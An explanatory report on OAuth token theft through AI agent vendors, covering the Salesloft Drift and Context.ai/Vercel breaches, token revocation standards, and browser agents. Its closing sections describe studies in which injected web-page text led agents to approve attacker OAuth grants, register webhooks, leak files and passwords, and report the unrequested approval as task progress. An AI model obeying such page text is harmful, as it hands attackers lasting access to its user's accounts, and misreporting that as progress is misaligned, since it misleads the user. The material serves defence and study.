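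From then on, the server sends the access token whenever it looks up or changes a record. If the token lasts two hours, Salesforce rejects it after that, and the server gets a new one by sending the refresh token and its client key to the part of Salesforce that issues tokens. Renewal does not involve Carla, so it continues even if she is on holiday or has moved to another job in the firm. The server can keep renewing access until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it, and the standard sets no maximum lifetime for refresh tokens.

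If Carla suspects a break-in, she might change her password and register a new phone for her login codes. Salesforce checks both when someone logs in, but a program that presents a valid token skips the login page. The chat agent therefore keeps working, and a thief's copy of its tokens may work too. Some services cancel an application's tokens when the user changes the password, but OAuth does not require it. Wes (2026), in *[DEEP RESEARCH] The account stealing your data may not be human*, compares the token to a contractor's badge that stays active after the company has secured the front door.

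The separation is deliberate, so that Carla can cut off the chat agent without disconnecting every other application, but she has to know that the chat agent is the problem. OAuth also requires the application to send its refresh token only to the server that issues tokens, never to the one that holds the records. This protects the refresh token from someone who intercepts requests for records, but not from an intruder on the application's own server, where the access and refresh tokens may both be stored.

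### From a code repository to customers' tokens

Salesloft, which has since combined with the software firm Clari, published its notices about the breach on the Clari/Salesloft *Trust Center*. In findings included there, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025. Between March and June the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, and downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. According to Mandiant's final summary, the attacker also used GitHub personal access tokens, which work in place of a developer's login, to search for secrets, and copied some that were stored in environment variables.

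The attacker then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connected services. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub, or from there into Amazon's cloud. Mandiant's public summary doesn't explain either step. A credential found in the code or environment variables would be an obvious way to get from GitHub to Amazon's cloud, but neither Salesloft nor Mandiant has confirmed this.

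Google analyst Tyler McLellan told CyberScoop (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*) that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attacker access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Each customer had granted access separately, and its token opened only its own account. This separation failed because Salesloft kept all the customers' tokens in one place that could be reached with one credential.

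The language model behind the chat agent played no known part in the breach. The US brokerage regulator FINRA titled its alert *Salesloft Drift AI supply chain attack*, which is accurate in that the vendor sold an AI product, but the published investigations describe no injected text or manipulated model. The attacker copied credentials from a breached host and used them from other computers. Neither a prompt injection filter nor a model that refused every suspicious instruction would have made a difference, and ordinary sales software with the same tokens would have exposed the same records. The chat agent mattered because it dealt with website visitors at any hour, with no employee there to log in, which gave customers a reason to leave access open.

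### The exports and the widening warning

Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the Salesforce thefts from 8 August, or possibly earlier, to at least 18 August. The attacker, whom Google tracks as UNC6395, exported large volumes of customer data, including accounts, user details, sales opportunities and support cases. The attacker got in with valid tokens from an application that Salesforce customers had approved, not through a flaw in Salesforce itself.

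The attacker deleted export jobs afterwards, but this did not remove the event logs. The theft was harder to detect while it was happening. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026), which reviews this and similar campaigns, describes activity that often looked like an integration's normal work and did not produce the usual sign-in anomalies. Monitoring employee accounts for strange logins would therefore have revealed little.

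On 9 August the attacker also used tokens from another Drift feature, Drift Email, to read mail in what Google calls "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could read only the mailboxes connected to Drift, not others in the same company. The software company Elastic found that one of its email accounts had been exposed this way, although its Salesforce records were unaffected.

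Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. Google told CyberScoop that the attacks stopped then. Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect Drift and said customers who did not use it with Salesforce were unaffected. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that this first notice did not mention stolen tokens. An administrator could have followed the instructions and got the chat agent working again without knowing that someone might have copied the company's customer records.

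Google repeated Salesloft's assurance about other customers in its report of 26 August. Two days later it disclosed the mailbox thefts and told all Drift customers to treat any token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. According to Krebs on Security, the attacker had taken valid tokens for hundreds of online services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. The revocation of 20 August had covered only Salesforce, so the Drift Email tokens apparently stayed valid until Google revoked them about eight days later.

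Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are secret strings that a program presents in place of a login. The customers had created these keys at the other services and given them to Drift, so Salesloft could stop using a key, but only the customer could cancel it. Different parties were therefore responsible for revoking different credentials exposed in the breach.

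| Credential | Who had to end it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce | 20 August |
| Drift Email's tokens for Google mailboxes | Google | About 28 August |
| Drift's OAuth tokens for other services | Salesloft, by changing its client keys | By 5 September |
| API keys that customers had given to Drift | Each customer, at the service concerned | When the customer acted |
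| Keys and passwords in the exported records | The owner or issuer of each | When someone found and replaced them |

Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Turning off the chat agent did not cancel the API keys, so Salesloft kept telling customers to revoke them.

Some companies had already reduced their exposure before the thefts. According to Sophos' *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025), the security firm Secureworks had shut down its use of Drift, including all integrations, in April. Sophos still used Drift, but without a direct connection to Salesforce. Companies often forget to remove applications they no longer use, and Microsoft warns that these keep their permissions and suggests reviewing any that have been inactive for 90 days or more. Such a review could have led a company to remove a forgotten Drift connection, but it would not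 have flagged one still used every day to chat with website visitors.

### How many organisations were affected

Austin Larsen, who co-wrote the Google report, told CyberScoop in August that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Google repeated that estimate to CyberScoop after extending its warning to services other than Salesforce. In early September, AJC's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025) gave the same number. The extortion group ShinyHunters later claimed to have stolen more than 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, according to *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025).

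These figures agree well but only weakly confirm one another. The newspaper's number probably comes from Google's. ShinyHunters, as an extortion group, has reasons to exaggerate, and the estimate of 700 was already public when it made its claim. It is also uncertain whether the group carried out the thefts. Larsen told Krebs on Security around the start of September that there was no compelling evidence that it did, although Microsoft's later review links the campaign to methods commonly associated with the group.

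Salesforce told Cybersecurity Dive that the attacker might have gained access to a "small number" of customers' accounts. The number may be small as a share of all Salesforce customers. The best available figure is about 700 organisations potentially affected, though theft has not been confirmed at all of them.

### What happened at Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2025), which protects and speeds up websites, published a detailed account of its own case. Visitors to its website could contact the company through Drift, and its staff handled customer support in Salesforce. The times below are in UTC.

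The attacker first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 on 12 August, using a credential stolen from the Drift integration, and listed the kinds of data stored there. Over the next two days the attacker studied the support cases, counted accounts and users, and checked how much data a program could request from Salesforce. After nearly 48 hours of inactivity, the attacker returned on the evening of 16 August and counted the support cases.

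The theft took just over three minutes. At 11:11 on 17 August the attacker logged in from a new internet address and started a bulk export of the support cases. By 11:15 the export was complete, and the attacker deleted the job to hide it. Cloudflare's investigators later reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

The attacker now had the text of the cases and customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers. The export did not include attached files, and Cloudflare found no intrusion into its own services or infrastructure. Salesloft revoked Drift's connections on 20 August, before Cloudflare had done anything to end the access or knew that the revocation concerned it. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the export.

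The stolen credential was usable at Cloudflare for about eight days, but the attacker needed only a few minutes to take the cases. A shorter-lived access token would not have helped much if the attacker could renew it. The attacker logged in on several days, which suggests either a long-lived token or repeated renewal, though Cloudflare does not specify which. Revoking the credential sooner might have prevented the loss, because the attacker spent more than four days looking around before the export.

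Tighter permissions would have made more difference. A chat agent that collects enquiries from website visitors may need to create or look up a contact, but it probably doesn't need to export every support case. Cloudflare recommends giving outside applications only the access they need, accepting their credentials only from expected IP addresses, and binding sessions to the software that opened them.

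The address restriction would probably have worked in this case. Salesloft told its partners that all genuine Drift traffic came from a published set of addresses and that they should treat any other successful connection as suspect. Both of the attacker's addresses at Cloudflare are on Salesloft's list of malicious addresses. The restriction is weaker against someone who has breached the vendor, because an intruder who can run programs inside Drift's environment may be able to send requests from an approved address.

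Cloudflare disabled the Drift user account, revoked the integration's client identifier and secrets, and removed Salesloft's software from its systems. It also disconnected every other outside application from Salesforce and gave each one new secrets before reconnecting it. It then had to identify which of its customers' secrets the attacker had found in the support cases.

### Credentials inside the stolen records

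Cloudflare did not ask customers for keys or passwords, but they sometimes pasted them into the free-text fields of support cases, along with logs and other details that might explain a fault. Its staff wrote software to search the stolen text for strings that looked like credentials and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. They replaced each token as soon as they found it and saw no suspicious activity involving any of them.

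Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these 104 tokens, which belonged to customers' Cloudflare accounts and worked independently of Salesforce. The attacker exported the text on 17 August, and Cloudflare replaced the tokens in the last week of the month, so some may have been exposed for over a week. Cloudflare could replace them because it had issued them, but customers had to change any passwords they had pasted in for other companies' services. Cloudflare notified affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the export.

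The campaign's main purpose was probably to collect credentials like these. Larsen and colleagues reached this conclusion because the attacker searched the exported data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. A Google Cloud spokesperson confirmed to AJC that the data contained victims' secrets.

The attacker may have begun trying the stolen credentials almost immediately. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attacker tested an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but the token was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where the token came from, but suggests that the attacker may have found it in the records of another Drift customer. CyberScoop reported that, as of late August, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials for further break-ins in its current investigations.

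Further breaches followed in November 2025, when Salesforce reported unusual activity involving applications from Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage customer relationships. Gainsight had earlier confirmed that it was a victim of the Drift campaign, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025). TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies affected* traces the new attack to the Drift theft and reports Google's estimate that it may have affected more than 200 Salesforce accounts. Gainsight's applications were connected to its customers' Salesforce records, which gave the attackers a way into those companies, some of which may never have used Drift.

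A breach at Telus Digital, a Canadian company that runs call centres and other services for large businesses, came to light in 2026. ShinyHunters claimed to have taken a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the group said it had found Telus's Google Cloud credentials in data from the Drift campaign. BleepingComputer examined a sample and confirmed that it contained call-centre records, which supports the claim that the group had data from Telus, but not its account of how it got in. If that account is true, Telus's customers lost data because of a token issued to a website chat agent. Even then, revoking the token would not have protected them, because Telus's cloud credentials had to be replaced separately.

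## The Context.ai and Vercel breach of 2026 and the revoking of tokens

Eight months after the Drift thefts, an attacker used a token held by another AI vendor, Context.ai, to get into Vercel, a larger company that hosts websites and web applications. Context.ai had offered an online workspace called AI Office Suite, whose agents wrote documents and could act in a user's other applications. A Vercel employee had connected the suite to a work Google account. The attacker stole the token for that account and eventually read secrets belonging to Vercel's customers.

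### From an office agent to customers' secrets

According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), dated 19 April, the company launched the suite for consumers in June 2025. In March 2026 it found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment, stopped the intrusion and hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike. It notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the consumer product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens for some of the suite's users.

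Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. According to Context.ai, at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to the company's Google Workspace. Vercel's bulletin mentions neither point, and Context.ai has an interest in having Vercel share the blame.

According to Vercel's bulletin (Vercel, 2026), last updated in October, the attacker took over the employee's Google account and used it to reach the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved into Vercel's internal systems and read secrets in customers' environment variables. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading it back, and Vercel has no evidence that the attacker obtained any of those. Vercel's systems could decrypt the other variables, so encryption did not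 protect them from someone already using those systems.

Marking a variable as sensitive was optional, and a developer who overlooked the setting left the secret readable. Vercel has since made new variables sensitive by default, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Vercel at first identified a limited group of affected customers and later added a small number of accounts, but it has not published a total. It closed the incident on 16 October.

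As in the Salesloft breach, the language model played no known part. Jaime Blasco of the security firm Nudge Security told The Hacker News that the attack needed no new AI technique. In his view, agent products make such thefts worse because they collect broad permissions from many companies and because their makers are often young firms without mature security programmes.

### What remains unconfirmed

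The first version of Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) dated the initial compromise to June 2024 and said the attacker had access for 22 months. On 21 April, Trend Micro corrected the date to February 2026 and the length of access to about two months. The original date could hardly have applied to a token for AI Office Suite, because that product did not exist until a year later.

The February date comes from Hudson Rock, another security firm, which found that password-stealing malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer that month. Hudson Rock offered this as a possible cause of the breach. Trend Micro lists it as confirmed, but Context.ai did not mention malware in its statement of 19 April.

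Neither company has explained how a stolen token, which normally allows only the actions it was granted, led to control of a whole Google account. It is also unclear how the attacker got from the Google account into Vercel's systems. Trend Micro suggests that the attacker may have used single sign-on, credentials found in mail or files, or another connected tool.

The bulletins also leave out when the attacker first used the token, which Trend Micro puts in March. If that was after Context.ai found the intruder, revoking the tokens on discovery would probably have prevented the breach at Vercel, but if it was before, revocation would have come too late to protect the employee's account.

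Some secrets may have leaked before Vercel warned anyone. One customer said OpenAI notified them on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, about an exposed key that had existed only at Vercel. This is a single report and does not establish that Vercel knew of a leak by then. A seller using the ShinyHunters name asked $2 million for the stolen data. Google's Austin Larsen, who also investigated the Drift thefts, thought the seller was probably an imposter.

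### What would have ended the access

| What the attacker could use | What would have ended it |
|---|---|
| Context.ai's cloud environment | Closing it, as Context.ai did in March |
| The copied Google token | Revoking the grant at Google |
| The employee's Google account | Resetting its login and ending every open session |
| The employee's Vercel account and Vercel's internal systems | Ending those sessions and replacing any credentials found there |
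| Secrets in customers' variables | Replacing each one at the service that issued it |

Closing a server in Amazon's cloud has no effect on a token that Google accepts. Context.ai could have treated every token in the environment as stolen as soon as it found the intruder, without waiting for proof. It did not mention doing so in its statement. Revoking tokens normally disconnects users who still need the product, but Context.ai was shutting the product down anyway.

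The employee or a Vercel administrator could also have removed the grant, but neither had any known reason to check for it. A routine password change might also have cancelled the token. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that a new password cancels tokens with access to mail, and the "Allow All" grant may well have included that access. Trend Micro's warning that OAuth tokens survive password changes is therefore too general.

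On 27 March, Google removed Context.ai's browser extension from its store. According to Blasco, the extension had a separate grant to read users' Google Drive files. Removal from the store stops new installations, but it would not by itself cancel grants that users had already made.

As with the keys in Cloudflare's support cases, revoking the stolen token could not protect secrets that the attacker had already read. Vercel warns customers that deleting a project, or even their whole account, is not enough either. In October 2026, attackers also used a key that nobody had cancelled, an old master key for LiteLLM, which is software that passes requests to different language models. They used it to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious release, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

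### How long a stolen token lasts

Expiry is the only safeguard here that needs no action after a theft. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour. That is also Google's default maximum, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period* (2021).

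If a thief copies a 60-minute access token at a random moment, the token has 30 minutes left on average. If a vendor holds 1,000 current tokens whose renewals are spread evenly over the hour, a thief who copies them all has 750 working tokens after 15 minutes, 500 after 30 minutes and none after an hour.

In practice, the thief may do worse than this if the product renews tokens only when an agent needs them, because many of the stored tokens will have expired. An intruder who stays on the host can do better by waiting for a renewal, using the new token for its full hour, and then taking the next one.

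A refresh token has no comparable average, because it works until someone revokes it or the issuing service's rules end it. If the thief can meet the service's other conditions for renewal, such as presenting the vendor's client key, and revocation comes after 30 days, the thief has had 720 hours of access, 1,440 times the average for the access token. Google also cancels refresh tokens that go unused for six months, according to Unified.to, which sells software for connecting applications. That limit doesn't affect a thief who uses the token regularly.

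Giving access tokens much shorter lifetimes helps less than the average time left on a stolen token suggests. The export of Cloudflare's support cases took about three minutes. A 60-minute token copied at a random moment in its lifetime has at least that long left 95 percent of the time, and a ten-minute token does 70 percent of the time.

### Why a token can outlive its revocation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to cancel a token early. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, made it a Proposed Standard, the same level as OAuth itself. The application sends the token and proof of its identity to the service that issued the token, which checks that the token belongs to that application and cancels it.

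RFC 7009 requires issuers that adopt it to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. When an application revokes a refresh token, an issuer that can revoke both should also revoke the related access tokens.

Lodderstedt and colleagues designed this revocation method to clean up unneeded tokens, and they state that it is not generally meant as a defence against theft. To cancel a token, the application has to send it. If a vendor shuts down after a breach and erases its token database before revoking the tokens, it may have no tokens left to send. The vendor can still ask the issuer to disable its client key, which blocks renewals that depend on that key.

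IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026) proposes a single command to cancel all of a user's refresh tokens. It was still a draft in February 2026, and it too recommends but does not require cancelling access tokens.

Access tokens are difficult to cancel because of how services check them. Some tokens are meaningless strings that a service has to look up with the issuer. Others are self-contained. They contain the account they open, what they permit and when they expire, along with the issuer's digital signature to prevent forgery, so a service can check them without contacting the issuer.

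Suppose Carla's chat agent from the earlier example receives a self-contained access token at 10:00, valid until 11:00, together with a refresh token. A thief copies both at 10:20. At 10:30 an administrator revokes the refresh token, so the issuer will no longer renew access. At 10:35 the thief presents the access token to the service that holds Carla's customer records. The token has a genuine signature, carries the right permission and is valid for another 25 minutes, so the service returns the records. The service has no record of the revocation, which only the issuer stored. The thief can keep using the access token until 11:00, half an hour after the administrator thought access had ended.

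*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (Insinuator, 2026), by researchers at the security firm ERNW, describes a delay in cutting off access in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations. After an administrator disables a user's account and revokes the refresh tokens, an ordinary access token may still work until it expires, which can take up to 90 minutes.

### Live checks and shared signals

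A service can close the gap by checking the token with the issuer on every call. The IETF published this live check, called token introspection, in 2015 as RFC 7662, which is also a Proposed Standard. In Carla's case, the service would have refused the thief at 10:35. The checks add traffic, since an agent that makes 1,000 calls in an hour causes 1,000 checks. Insinuator reports that Microsoft told customers this would be too expensive at its scale. Entra ID does not support RFC 7009 either.

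A service can reduce the traffic from live checks by caching each result for a minute, but a revoked token may then work for up to another minute. Live checks also can't stop an undetected theft, because the issuer will confirm that the stolen token is valid. At Context.ai, they would have helped only after someone revoked the tokens.

Continuous access evaluation avoids the constant queries by having the issuer notify services when something changes. If an administrator disables an account, a service that is notified can reject that account's tokens before they expire. The Shared Signals Framework sets out how companies send each other these notices, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines notices about changes to a login session. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) describes the intended users as "human or robotic", so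 the standard covers agents as well as people.

The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops standards for online identity, approved both as final specifications in September 2025. Developers first tested their products against the final versions the following month (OpenID Foundation, *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*, 2025). A further profile, meant to help different companies' products work together, is not yet final. The working group agreed in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

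Microsoft has offered continuous access evaluation in Entra ID since before the standard was final. Entra ID sends a notice when an account is deleted or disabled, a password is changed, multifactor authentication is newly enabled, an administrator revokes all of a user's refresh tokens, or a user is rated high risk. According to Microsoft, up to 15 minutes can pass before a notice takes effect.

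ERNW's researchers obtained readable tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services and found that only 33 of them, or 4.5 percent, supported the feature. Azure Key Vault, where companies store secrets, showed no sign of support. Delays in the services that do support it are a smaller problem. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected a token within 10 to 40 seconds of an event, while Exchange, which handles mail, often took up to five minutes. These times are rough because the researchers made only three measurements for each combination of service and event.

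Even a covered service accepts ordinary tokens, which do not respond to notices. The application chooses which kind to request, so a thief with a refresh token can request an ordinary one. Microsoft's list of events also omits a user withdrawing consent from a single application, which is the obvious response to a breach at a vendor such as Context.ai.

Microsoft lets tokens under continuous evaluation last up to 28 hours because it expects notices to end them sooner if necessary. If no notice arrives, a 28-hour token copied at a random point in its lifetime works for another 14 hours on average. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) questions these longer lifetimes. However, only seven of the 33 services in ERNW's sample issued such long-lived tokens, and administrators can restore the usual 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign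 in.

Rules about network location worked much better in ERNW's tests. All four services immediately rejected tokens sent from a forbidden address in every measurement. Such a rule can stop a thief even if nobody knows about the theft, but, as at Drift, it is weak against an intruder inside the vendor's own systems.

### Tokens that work only with a key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. A sender-bound token also requires a private key held by the client, the program to which the issuer gave the token. In one method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the client creates a private key and a matching public key, and the issuer ties the token to the public key. With each request, the client uses the private key to sign a statement of the request's time, address and type, which a thief with only the token cannot do.

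Mutual TLS instead binds a token to a certificate, and the client proves it holds the certificate's key when it opens an encrypted connection. The IETF published mutual TLS for OAuth as RFC 8705 in 2020 and DPoP as RFC 9449 in 2023, both as Proposed Standards. In its advice on identity for AI agents, NIST expects DPoP to reduce many kinds of token theft for human and non-human users.

How much a bound token would have helped at Context.ai depends on where the company kept the key. If the key was in a file beside the tokens, the intruder could have copied both. If it was in a hardware module that signs requests but never releases the key, the intruder could have used the tokens only while inside Context.ai's environment. The shutdown in March would have ended that access, even though Context.ai did not yet know about the stolen tokens. Google would also have had to issue bound tokens and check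 them.

Microsoft's version, Token Protection, ties tokens to a particular device. Office 365 IT Pros says it complements continuous evaluation because it is meant to stop a thief from exchanging a stolen refresh token for new access tokens. Neither Token Protection nor DPoP stops an attacker who steers the agent, since the agent's own program signs the attacker's requests with the correct key.

### What this costs an agent that works unattended

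Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes across the board, but this made its services less reliable and didn't remove the risk. For example, an agent that works for eight hours each night has to renew its token seven times if tokens last 60 minutes, and 47 times if they last ten. If one renewal in 1,000 fails and the agent gives up when that happens, the job stops early on 0.7 percent of nights with the longer tokens and 4.6 percent with the shorter ones, or about 3 and 17 nights a year. Retrying after a brief fault would avoid most of these failures.

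That assumes the agent's software can renew tokens properly. According to the newsletter cysleuths, an April 2026 review of 14 popular MCP clients found that none fully implemented renewal, which left servers relying on long-lived credentials. A server developer who shortens token lifetimes for safety may therefore cut off users and then decide to lengthen the lifetimes again.

Retrying does not help when the service requires a person to log in. If an employee changes a Google password, an agent that reads that employee's mail stops until the employee signs in again. According to Unified.to, Google also limits each application to 100 live refresh tokens per account and cancels the oldest without warning when the application exceeds the limit. An agent product that requests a new refresh token in every session could eventually disconnect one of its own long-running jobs.

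Central checks add another point of failure. If the issuer is unreachable, a service that depends on live checks must either refuse every agent or accept unchecked tokens. Location rules can also block legitimate work when a cloud provider moves an agent to a machine with a different address. Similarly, an agent that resumes on a new virtual machine cannot use its old bound tokens unless it can still reach the key.

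Microsoft is extending faster revocation to programs that log in under their own identity. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) describes guidance under which a disabled, deleted or high-risk program can lose access to Microsoft Graph, the company's main interface to its business services, within a few minutes instead of 60 to 90 minutes. The program has to request the feature, and licensing and coverage limits apply.

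Galluzzo and Regenscheid accept that refresh tokens may last longer than access tokens, but for non-human users they recommend adding device registration and ways to detect a compromise, along with revocation and key binding where possible. The agent's developer also has to plan for revocation in the middle of a job. An agent paying 400 invoices overnight might lose access after 250. Unless it has kept a record of the completed payments somewhere safe, it may pay some suppliers twice when someone restarts it in the morning.

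## Browser agents working in logged-in accounts

A browser agent clicks and types on websites where its user is already logged in, so it often needs no token of its own. The websites treat its actions as the user's, so an attacker who steers the agent for a few minutes can have it approve access that lasts for months.

### Cookies, contexts and origins

When Carla, the sales manager from the earlier example, logs in to a website, the site sends her browser a cookie, which usually contains a long random string. The site records that the string belongs to her account, and her browser sends it back with every request. The string shows which login a request belongs to, but not who is making the request. A thief who copies it after she logs in can therefore use her account without going through two-factor authentication. According to Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions*,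 the copy keeps working even after she removes the malware that stole it.

A browser context holds one such set of cookies. If an agent opens a website in a new context, the site treats it as a new visitor, even if Carla is logged in to the site in another window. But the agent can use every login in the context where it is working, such as those for mail, billing and a bank.

Within a context, browsers keep websites apart through the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one origin from reading pages on another. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol, host name and port. A script on a recipe site, for example, can't read Carla's mail in the next tab.

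The policy works for scripts because the browser runs them and can identify where each one came from. An agent reads the recipe page as text and may then click something in the mailbox. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes how these browsers give the model a history of the user's instructions and the agent's observations and responses as context for its next step. Text from the recipe site is still in that history when the agent acts in the mailbox, and the mail service receives the click as if Carla had made it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warns that a compromised agent with access to arbitrary sites effectively bypasses the browser's separation between them.

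### Approvals that the user never requested

In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested whether text on a web page could lead an agent to give an outsider lasting access to its user's account. The agents ran on either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 and used Browser Use, an open-source framework that passes each page to the model as text. Hossen built the test websites and put the injected text on a different origin from the service the simulated attacker wanted to reach.

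In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on that page presented approving access as part of the work and linked to the service's approval page for an outside application requesting access to the user's workspace. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The guide included an address for a webhook, a setting that makes a service send data to a chosen web address whenever something happens in the account. This webhook would have sent the account's billing events to the attacker.

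Without a defence, the agents approved the access in all 53 runs of the first scenario and registered the webhook in all 20 runs of the second. In all 53 approvals, the screen showed a permission code containing the word "privileged", and in ten the page also displayed an instruction to review the details first. The agents then reported the approval to the user as progress on the task.

Hossen included three controls:

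- **Harmless text.** With a harmless note in place of the injected one, no agent tried to approve or register anything in 92 runs.
- **A requested action.** When the user's own task named the application and account, or the webhook address, the action was legitimate, and a good defence had to let it through.
- **The wrong account.** The user authorized access to an archive workspace, but the page requested access to the main one. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong workspace in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch and did not submit it in any of eight.

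One defence was a written instruction telling the model that only the user's task could authorize an approval and that page text was untrusted. The other was a check at the service, which received a list of what the task authorized before the agent started and rejected any approval or webhook not on it. The table shows the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the approval scenario. The labelled pages marked the note as untrusted in their code and used standard OAuth wording, while the neutral pages did neither.

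| Defence | Unrequested approvals, neutral pages | Unrequested approvals, labelled pages | Requested approvals completed, neutral pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Written instruction | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Check at the service | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A developer who tested the instruction only on the labelled pages would have thought it worked well. With ten runs, though, the true failure rate on the neutral pages could be from about 35 to 93 percent. Hossen did not test the instruction on GPT-5.5.

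Across both models and scenarios, the service's check blocked the attack in all 70 runs and allowed the requested action in all 73. The blocked attacks are limited evidence that the check works, because both attack tasks authorized nothing, so the service had an empty list and rejected everything. The runs with the wrong account are better evidence, because the service had to distinguish between two similar requests. However, Hossen either wrote the list by hand or extracted it from tasks with fixed wording. A program that had to work out what an ordinary request authorizes would make mistakes. A real service would also need to identify when an agent was using the session and receive the list by a route that web pages could not alter.

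The 100 percent success rate depends on the models and on a direct, visible note. On the labelled pages, GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, approved the access in four of ten runs, and in none when Hossen used a less direct note in small print. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved it in four of ten runs with the less direct note. Some real services also ask the user to log in again before an approval, but the test service did not.

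Hossen calls this a confused deputy problem, a term that Norm Hardy introduced in 1988. Hardy's example was a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file and also let its users choose where to save their output. A user who named the billing file could get the compiler to overwrite it. In Hossen's tests, the web page determined how the agent used the authority of the user's login. The usual defence against forged web requests doesn't help, because it checks that a request came from the service's own form, and the agent filled in the genuine form.

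### Access that remains after the browser closes

Suppose Carla's agent starts a task at 14:00, approves an attacker's application at 14:03 and finishes at 14:10, when the browser closes and deletes its cookies. The attacker can no longer steer the agent, but the approval created an OAuth grant, like those that customers gave Drift, and the application can still use it from its own server. If Carla finds and revokes the grant 30 days later, the attacker will have had access to her account for about 30 days after a ten-minute browser session.

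A webhook is in some ways worse, because the attacker doesn't need a credential. The service sends each new billing event to the attacker's address until someone deletes that address from the account's settings. After an attacker steers a browser agent, the company therefore has to check those settings as well as end the session.

Hossen's server recorded approvals but did not issue tokens or send events. The study therefore measured how often agents set up access, but it did not test whether that access lasts. The claim that it lasts is based on how grants and webhooks normally work.

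Blocking the agent may only delay the attack. In 49 of the 53 approval runs that the service blocked, the agent ended by telling the user to approve the request as a next step. A user who trusts that advice would approve it themselves, and a check that applies only to agents would not stop them. Hossen recommends that the service send its decision directly to the user instead of relying on the agent's summary.

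### What different browsers exposed in 2025

A steered agent's reach depends first on which browser it uses. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) compared agents of several designs. They placed instructions in comments and images on a test website, gave the agents ordinary tasks such as summarising a page, and reported that each type of attack succeeded 80 to 100 percent of the time.

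Do Browser, an extension in the user's own browser, exposed the most. It could use the user's logged-in sites, autofilled passwords and the permissions the user had given to websites. In the demonstrations, it joined a video meeting with the camera and microphone on, sent a saved Facebook password to the attackers and posted a false confession of theft on Twitter.

Browser Use, which Hossen later tested, started a clean browser on the user's computer with none of the user's existing logins. The agent could still read local files and sent one to the attackers' server. A new browser context separates cookies but does not by itself protect anything else on the computer.

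OpenOperator ran in a remote browser without access to the user's files or logins. The attackers could still crash it by making it reload a page endlessly. OpenAI's Operator also ran in a remote browser, but users could log in to websites there and stay logged in for later sessions. When a user who was logged in to the test site asked for a summary and told Operator to handle the job from start to finish, it posted an embarrassing comment under the user's name. Making Operator post without confirmation was much harder when the user had not given that broad instruction.

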